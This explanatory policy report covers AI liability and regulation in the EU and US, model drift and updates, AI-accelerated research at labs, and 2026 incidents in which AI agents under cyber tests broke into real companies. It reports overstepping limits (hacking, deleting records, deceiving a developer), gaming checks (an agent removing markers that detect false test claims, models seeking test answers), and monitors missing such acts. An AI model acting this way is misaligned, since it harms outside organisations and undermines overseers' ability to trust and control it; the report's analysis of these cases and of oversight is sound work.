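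New EU product liability rules cover software, including AI, that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

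These rules cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They don't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A patient could claim if diagnostic software missed a treatable cancer, but someone whose home purchase fell through because of a faulty credit score could not.

The European Commission's AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the people whom product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had breached a duty of care, courts could also have presumed in some cases that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Critics had argued that it overlapped with the product rules and would add legal uncertainty. Rejected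 borrowers and job applicants now depend on national law or on the GDPR, which allows compensation for unlawful use of personal data, and they usually have to prove causation without the directive's presumption.

### Who enforces the rules in Colorado

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's new duties on notices, data correction and human review, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. The state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, so a company that failed to notify 500 people could in theory owe $10 million. But until 2030, a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before any lawsuit if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw wants the rules to limit those two exceptions to systemic or uncorrected failures. A chance to fix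 a mistake is reasonable for a small company that misread a complicated rule, but it does little for someone whose notice arrives after another tenant has moved into the flat.

The attorney general can't act for now because of a court order in the lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed on 9 April 2026. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the order on 27 April, after Colorado, xAI and the Justice Department had agreed to it. It covers both the original act and its replacement, and protects companies from investigation and penalties for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI has until about 17 December to file that request, though Moore & Van Allen caution that it may not.

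The order postpones enforcement and permanently protects companies from penalties for what they do while it lasts. If the court has not ruled by January and a company ignores an applicant's request for a review that month, the applicant can't sue under the act and the attorney general may never be able to penalise the violation.

### The federal challenge to state laws

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order named only Colorado's law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer (2026) describes the Justice Department's involvement in that case as apparently the federal government's first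 attempt since the order to have a court strike down a state AI law.

The order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the Justice Department needs a legal argument. It claims that Colorado's 2024 act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The White House adviser David Sacks said that no state should require AI models to alter "truthful output". Much of this argument no longer applies. The replacement act drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains, and a company can tell someone that software helped to refuse them a loan without changing the software's output.

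The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has suggested in a draft policy statement that some state restrictions affecting the accuracy of AI output may conflict with the federal law against deception. The draft was still a proposal in mid-October, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026).

The practical case for uniform rules is stronger. A developer usually sells the same product across the country, so each new state law adds costs, which are hardest on small companies. A national lender may soon have to offer appeals under California's rules, send notices under Colorado's and search for less discriminatory models under Illinois's. Even Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, and attorney general, Phil Weiser, warned that a "state-by-state patchwork" would make it harder to build a strong technology sector (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in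 Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026)).

The states answer that they have always protected consumers and that there is no national law to replace theirs. In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026, but the National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) says Congress's efforts have "sputtered". The federal government has also removed the effects test from its main credit rule. The cost of 50 different laws is a good reason for Congress to pass one that protects people at least as well, but a much weaker reason to block state laws first, because refused applicants would lose a right to appeal with nothing to replace it.

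States could still bring cases like the one against Earnest after a federal victory over Colorado, because Massachusetts relied on general consumer protection and discrimination law. Companies would still face 50 sets of state rules, with fewer specific instructions on how to comply.

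## Systems that change after approval

A test before use shows how one version of a system works on the people and in the conditions of the time. The result becomes less informative as those people or conditions change, even if the system stays the same, and it also becomes less informative when the developer retrains the system. Some systems also keep learning from the cases they handle, and a few rewrite their own code or help to build their successors.

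### The world drifts

Drift is a change in people or conditions that makes a model less accurate over time. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model because Covid-19 had caused many false alarms. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues found that alerts from the same model rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals as the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

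Most drift is slower and harder to notice, as with the Spanish prison formula that is still based on data about inmates from the early 1990s. A deployer can watch for drift by comparing predictions with outcomes, but a parole board that predicts arrests within two years must wait two years to compare them. Changes in the inputs show up sooner but don't reveal every problem, because a fever looks the same in the data even when its usual cause has changed.

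### The developer retrains, or the system learns in use

Retraining on recent cases is the usual remedy for drift, but it produces a different model. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 920. The gain of 20 could be 60 cases that are newly right and 40 that are newly wrong. Staff who had learned where the old version tended to fail may trust the new one on cases it now gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a more accurate update can reduce the combined accuracy of a person and the software. A deployer therefore has to retest its reviewers as well as the model.

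Some systems, such as certain fraud detectors, adjust themselves with each new case, so a model that a regulator tests on Monday will have changed by Friday. An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases can also change its behavior, even if the underlying model stays the same. Two loan applicants with identical records might get different answers a week apart because of what the agent wrote down in between. To reproduce the first decision, the bank would need a copy of the notes as they were when the agent made it.

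### Refusals that preserve an error

Retraining can't correct an error if the system prevents the evidence from appearing. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. Its records contain only 40 loans to recent immigrants, all made during a recession, and six of those borrowers defaulted. The model therefore estimates a 15% risk for this group, although the true figure is now 6%. The bank refuses them all, so it gets no new repayment data on them and trains next year's model on the same 40 loans.

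The opposite error tends to correct itself. If the model estimates a 5% risk for a group whose true risk is 15%, the bank lends to 1,000 of them, about 150 default, and the next model raises its estimate. Lenders therefore correct underestimates of risk much faster than overestimates, which is bad for groups that banks have rarely served. The random approvals described earlier would probably show whether the refused immigrants' risk is overestimated. Among 200 of them, the bank would expect about 12 defaults if the true risk is 6% and 30 if it is 15%.

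### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect the very thing it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) called this performative prediction, in a paper of that name. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the people and outcomes that result when an organisation uses the model. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average error on fixed data. Here the data depend on θ as well, so the quantity to minimise is:

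average of error(*z*, θ), over cases *z* drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the most accurate one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data does not change it.

Suppose a bank charges riskier borrowers more interest, and the higher payments make some of them default. Suppose also that for one group, the actual default rate is 4% plus 0.6 times the forecast. The bank retrains its model each year and uses last year's default rate as the new forecast.

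| Year | Forecast | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 8.2% | 8.9% |
| Eventually | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The forecast settles at 10%, which matches the actual default rate. But if the bank had kept charging these borrowers as though their risk were 5%, only 7% would have defaulted. The final model would pass a calibration test, which can't show that the bank's own interest rate causes some of the defaults. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles like this when the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, if each extra point of forecast risk caused more than one extra point of default, the forecasts would keep rising.

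Acting on a forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicted. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert then looks like a false alarm in the records. A model retrained on those records could learn to ignore the warning signs it had correctly detected.

### Planned changes to medical devices

American law has fairly well-developed rules for planned updates to medical devices. A company normally needs new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 Congress has let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without applying again. In its guidance for AI, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and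 releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact.

Suppose a company sells a model that screens photographs of the retina. It catches 88% of patients with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. The plan allows the company to retrain the model on new photographs and to add a second type of camera. Under the protocol, the company must test each new version on patients from clinics that supplied no training data, including 400 with the disease. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of diseased patients caught must be at least 85%, and the model must correctly clear at least 88% of patients without the disease. The assessment lists poor results on the new camera as the main risk, so each version must meet both standards on each camera separately.

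| Proposed update | Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new photographs | Catches 90% (interval 87% to 93%), clears 91% | Release it and inform clinics |
| Add the second camera | Catches 94%, clears 84% | Keep the old version |
| Detect glaucoma as well | Outside the plan | Apply to the FDA again |

The company might believe that catching more disease justifies the extra false alarms in the second update, but it can't change the standard after seeing the result. The size of the test also matters. With only 100 diseased patients, the interval around the same 90% would have started at about 83%, and the first update would have failed.

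A badly written plan can still let quality decline. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied a danger they call bio-creep, in which small losses add up over successive updates. If each version may be two percentage points worse than the one before, five updates can reduce the share of disease detected from 88% to 78%. A fixed minimum, as in the example, prevents this. A company that tries many versions on the same test patients may also end up with one that works well only on those patients, so it needs new test cases from time to time.

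These plans work best for a device with a narrow task and a clear right answer. It would be much harder to write one for a language model that advises on any medical question, because nobody could list the changes or agree on a test for each.

### Updates under EU and Colorado law

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the developer did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the developer set out and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications. The developer must also monitor performance throughout the system's life and limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought takes on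 the developer's duties.

The FDA reviews a company's plan for changes, whereas the developer of a credit model usually assesses its own system under the AI Act. The developer could therefore write a very broad plan and then judge that all its updates fall within it. A regulator can challenge this only after people have received decisions from the new version.

A company that launches a high-risk system early to avoid the act's postponed duties will lose that benefit if it later changes the design significantly, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, which the act's recitals treat as equivalent to a significant design change. The rule could discourage repairs. For example, a developer that finds its old model unfair to one group might hesitate to redesign it, because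 that would bring the whole system under the act. A small correction probably wouldn't count, but no court has decided how large a change must be.

Colorado's 2026 act requires developers to notify deployers of material updates. Without notice, a bank that uses a model over the internet may not know that the developer has replaced it. The notice helps applicants only if the bank then tests the new version on its own cases, but the act no longer requires impact assessments.

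### Software that works on its successor

All these rules assume that people decide on a change and can describe it beforehand. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this assumption can fail. It describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests the new versions and builds on the promising ones. The agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it stayed the same. In another experiment, the researchers wanted the agent to stop falsely claiming that it had run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims.

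The largest AI developers keep more control than this, but they also use AI to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of new models. AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term people use in two senses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, applies it to any use of AI to speed up the development of later AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reserves it for a system that designs its successor with no human help. Recursive self-improvement in the first sense is already happening. OpenAI wrote in September that the fully autonomous kind "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

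### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Work counts as led by Claude at the second-highest level, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached the top level.

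About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the software misses violations. Anthropic could find out more by planting known violations, as a bank can plant wrong recommendations to test its reviewers.

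OpenAI measures how often agents finish research tasks on their own. It estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25% of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

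Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that part of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. For example, suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and coding tasks, and agents always succeed at 79% of the monitoring tasks and 25% of the coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every main idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant.

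Neither company's figure shows how much faster research is going. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff trying to measure this. The company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as the cause. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which are easier to measure.

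Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Such estimates may simply be too high, but a large gain on part of the work can also produce a much smaller one overall. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast, and even completing that half instantly would only double the pace. Kwa, a METR researcher, uses similar reasoning to question estimates based on how much code a company writes. This limit no longer applies if AI also speeds up the other half, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further.

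### Developers' own thresholds

The main developers have promised to add safeguards when AI can do enough of their research. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the "if-then" pattern these promises follow. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay development or release.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace would take one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. By the time it reaches the threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

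Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches "High" if it helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if for several months it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. In a recent internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. That closely resembles the "High" condition, though a poll is not a formal finding. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds.

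Google DeepMind's 2025 framework distinguishes between AI that substantially speeds up progress and AI that can fully automate a research team's work.

The weakness is that each company writes its own threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and can revise it. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In August, Anthropic again concluded that it had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a post quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential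 RSI in 2027*, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed.

METR's figures don't settle this, because they compare recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to 2018–2024. The dispute also shows that measuring the pace of progress gives a late warning. A company needs months of results to establish that its pace has doubled, and it works at the faster pace during those months. A test of what a model can do would give earlier warning. Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could run in principle. For research, such a test might have AI carry out a whole project without help, from the first idea to a better model.

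### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant changes to it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The act doesn't limit automated research or require anyone's approval to continue it.

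In the EU, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail and generally calls for independent evaluators to take part.

California's law is clearer than the EU's about unreleased internal models, which matter most here because they are the systems behind Anthropic's speed-up. The EU's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, and how far they cover a model used only by the company's own researchers is less certain. A fixed number of operations is also a weak test in both places, since better methods let a company build a more capable model with the same amount of computing.

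### Publishing the pace

OpenAI and Anthropic both favour more disclosure. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to track and publish signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a company divides its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

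One objection to disclosure is that companies can choose flattering measures. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% aren't comparable, since one is a share of work and the other a success rate. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* suggests common measurements, which would help if someone other than the companies could check them. Another objection is that details of what speeds up research would help competitors. That is a good reason to keep methods secret, but it hardly applies to a single figure for the overall pace. Disclosure doesn't slow research by itself, but a government would struggle to decide when to act without it.

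### Outside evaluation

Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's assessment suggests both the value and the limits of such work. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the argument on trust.

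Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he replied that the material was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A regulator could receive the full version in confidence, as European courts can with a credit agency's trade secrets.

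An evaluator who needs a company's permission also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR takes no payment for evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has contradicted Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of independence. A legal right of access would protect independence better, because a company could not then respond to a critical report by choosing a friendlier evaluator.

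### Licensing

A licensing system would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before training a very powerful model or using one to automate its research. Unlike an evaluator, the regulator could refuse permission. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses licensing as an option.

Opponents say that licences would protect large companies from new competitors and push research abroad. Limiting the requirement to the few companies at the frontier would address much of the concern about competition, but not the concern about research moving abroad. Some people who want stricter rules raise a technical objection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make very advanced AI reliably follow human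 values. A licensing body could still check things that people do understand, such as protection against theft and the monitoring of agents. It could also refuse permission when a developer has no convincing case for safety, though it is uncertain whether it would refuse a powerful company.

Political and industry leaders disagree about whether to regulate or slow AI development. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown, and that President Trump dismissed the risks as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted both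 a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. OpenAI paused some training in August after one of its models broke into another company's systems, which shows that a company can stop. But long voluntary pauses are unlikely, because rivals that don't stop gain an advantage.

### A treaty to halt the work

Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition under their draft treaty, which sets these limits on training:

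| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. Under the treaty, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check what their owners use them for. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without that ban, the limits would soon weaken. If better methods tripled the efficiency of training each year, after three years a training run at the upper limit would achieve what once took 27 times as many operations.

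The research ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a new training method can fit in a short document, while a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and specialised hardware. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers as well as chip monitoring. It also allows the coalition, after trying milder measures such as sanctions, to disrupt dangerous projects in countries that refuse to join. This disruption could itself lead to conflict.

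Scher and colleagues admit many of the treaty's drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some sensitive information, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They reply that even a 10% risk of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that governments limit much smaller risks in fields such as nuclear power. This argument depends heavily on the size of the risk, so someone who puts it at one in a million could accept the reasoning and still reject the treaty.

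Another common objection is that a country that stops will lose to one that doesn't. Scher and colleagues largely agree, and estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They therefore want a global agreement that the United States and China can each verify for themselves. They accept that the political will for this does not exist, and propose introducing the agreement in stages.

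A government can build the means to verify a pause in frontier AI development before deciding whether to pause. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause this development. Tracking chips would cost money and reveal some commercial information, but Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development.

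## Autonomous systems in cyberspace

An AI agent that breaks into computers over the internet can harm an organisation that never agreed to deal with it and doesn't know who sent it. The agent can also take thousands of steps before anybody notices. The organisation and the sender may be in different countries, with no regulator or court that has power over both. A refused loan applicant, by contrast, knows which bank made the decision, and the applicant and the bank are usually under the same country's law.

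In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, dealt with an intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion "end to end", reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company didn't know which model powered the agents, or even whether it was publicly downloadable. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to ElcomSoft, a software company. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with their usual refusals switched off, and the models had searched for the answers to the test.

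Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. At one minute each, a person would need about 293 hours to check them, or more than seven working weeks. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth, and a search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious.

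In all four cases, Claude was told to attack a fictional target in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the exercises, all built by the same outside partner, connected to the real internet. No person chose the real targets, although people had decided to test the models' hacking skills. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products, which is normal in such tests.

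| Model | What it did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | It stopped once it recognised that they were real |
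| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's early view is that this was no worse than the others |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on that reasoning. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the record and added signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but Mythos 5 needed something outside the model to stop it.

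Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models were right this time that they were in a simulation. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

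Other developers had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems after the testing firm Irregular accidentally gave it internet access (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test run by Irregular, according to a report quoted by Willison (2026). The model had treated the credentials it used as within the scope of the test, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

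These tests were slow enough for people to stop. Anthropic's runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, but the company didn't find the January incident until August. Britain's AI Security Institute did much better in July, when agents it was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions, including an attempt to deceive a real software developer. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that the institute's security team noticed the traffic leaving the network and contained the incident within about an hour.

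### The EU inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July disclosures before telling the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library.

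The Commission's AI Office sent questions about security and testing to more than 30 developers in August. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had changed their risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

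The European Commission plans to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it is still assessing the replies. It could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but so far it has not found that either broke the law.

Whether the Commission can intervene depends on an exemption in the EU AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a planned trial outside the laboratory. These developers had planned to stay inside a simulation, so the exemption may still cover them.

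The Commission has explained its position in three different ways. It told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market. It told Tech Policy Press, where Soares's article appeared, that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

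The official's version is the easiest to reconcile with the exemption but the least useful. Poor containment, the mistake that matters, happens before the model gets out. If the duties start only once the model is out, the developer may have broken none of them. The second version would cover poor containment but leave the exemption with little effect for the most powerful models. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the act, told MLex that assessing incidents case by case doesn't give enough legal certainty, and that the act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad.

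Lawyers also disagree about the AI Office's powers. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told MLex the office can't restrict a model on the European market. Soares reports that it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and the act's text supports Soares. But a recall achieves little if the model was never on sale, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a developer can say it has switched to a different model. An order to keep models off the internet until the developer has fixed its test environment would deal with the problem more directly.

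### International law and a damaged hospital

Suppose a private company in country A uses an agent to look for security weaknesses in its clients' networks. The agent strays into a hospital network in country B and disables it, forcing surgeons to postpone operations. Nobody at the company chose the hospital as a target, and country A's government knew nothing about the agent.

Sovereignty is a state's right to control what happens on its own territory. Many governments accept that one state can violate another's sovereignty through a cyber operation, at least if it stops equipment from working. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial study by international lawyers, takes the same view. Britain argues that international law has no such separate rule for cyberspace. Even if the rule exists, it binds only states, so the company hasn't breached it. Country B has a claim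 against country A only if the law treats the agent's conduct as A's own.

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own bodies and of private parties acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation. If a company's AI agent broke into a network in country B, country A would fall far short of that standard if it had only licensed the company or bought its products. If A's army had run the agent, A would be responsible, because a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. A could hardly avoid responsibility by saying that its software had chosen the wrong target. The hardest case would be one in which A hired a contractor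 to enter one network in B and the contractor's agent entered another, because a court would have to decide whether A controlled an operation whose target the agent had changed.

A duty of due diligence can apply to country A even if the attack is not its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. France, Germany and the Netherlands apply this rule to cyberspace, while the United States and Britain have not accepted that it is binding there. Even if it is binding, country A has to take only reasonable steps, and only once it knows about the attack, or perhaps should have known. If the agent finishes within an hour, there may be nothing left to stop. After the incidents of 2026, it is hard for governments to claim that such accidents are unforeseeable,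 but a general warning about agents does not mean that country A knew about this particular attack.

The UN's voluntary norms are a more practical option for country B. A group of government experts agreed on 11 norms in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under these norms, states should not damage critical infrastructure, including hospitals, and should respond when another state asks for help with a malicious attack coming from their territory. B could therefore ask A to find the company and make it disconnect the agent. A could refuse without breaking any law, or reply that the norm on malicious attacks doesn't apply because this was an accident.

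In 2025, states agreed to replace the UN's temporary working groups on cyber security with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which started work in 2026. It could clarify whether the norms cover accidents caused by private agents. But it works by consensus, so a single government can block a change, and companies have no vote.

Criminal law doesn't fill the gap either. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention requires its members to punish intentional break-ins, and nobody at the company intended one. The hospital would probably have to sue.

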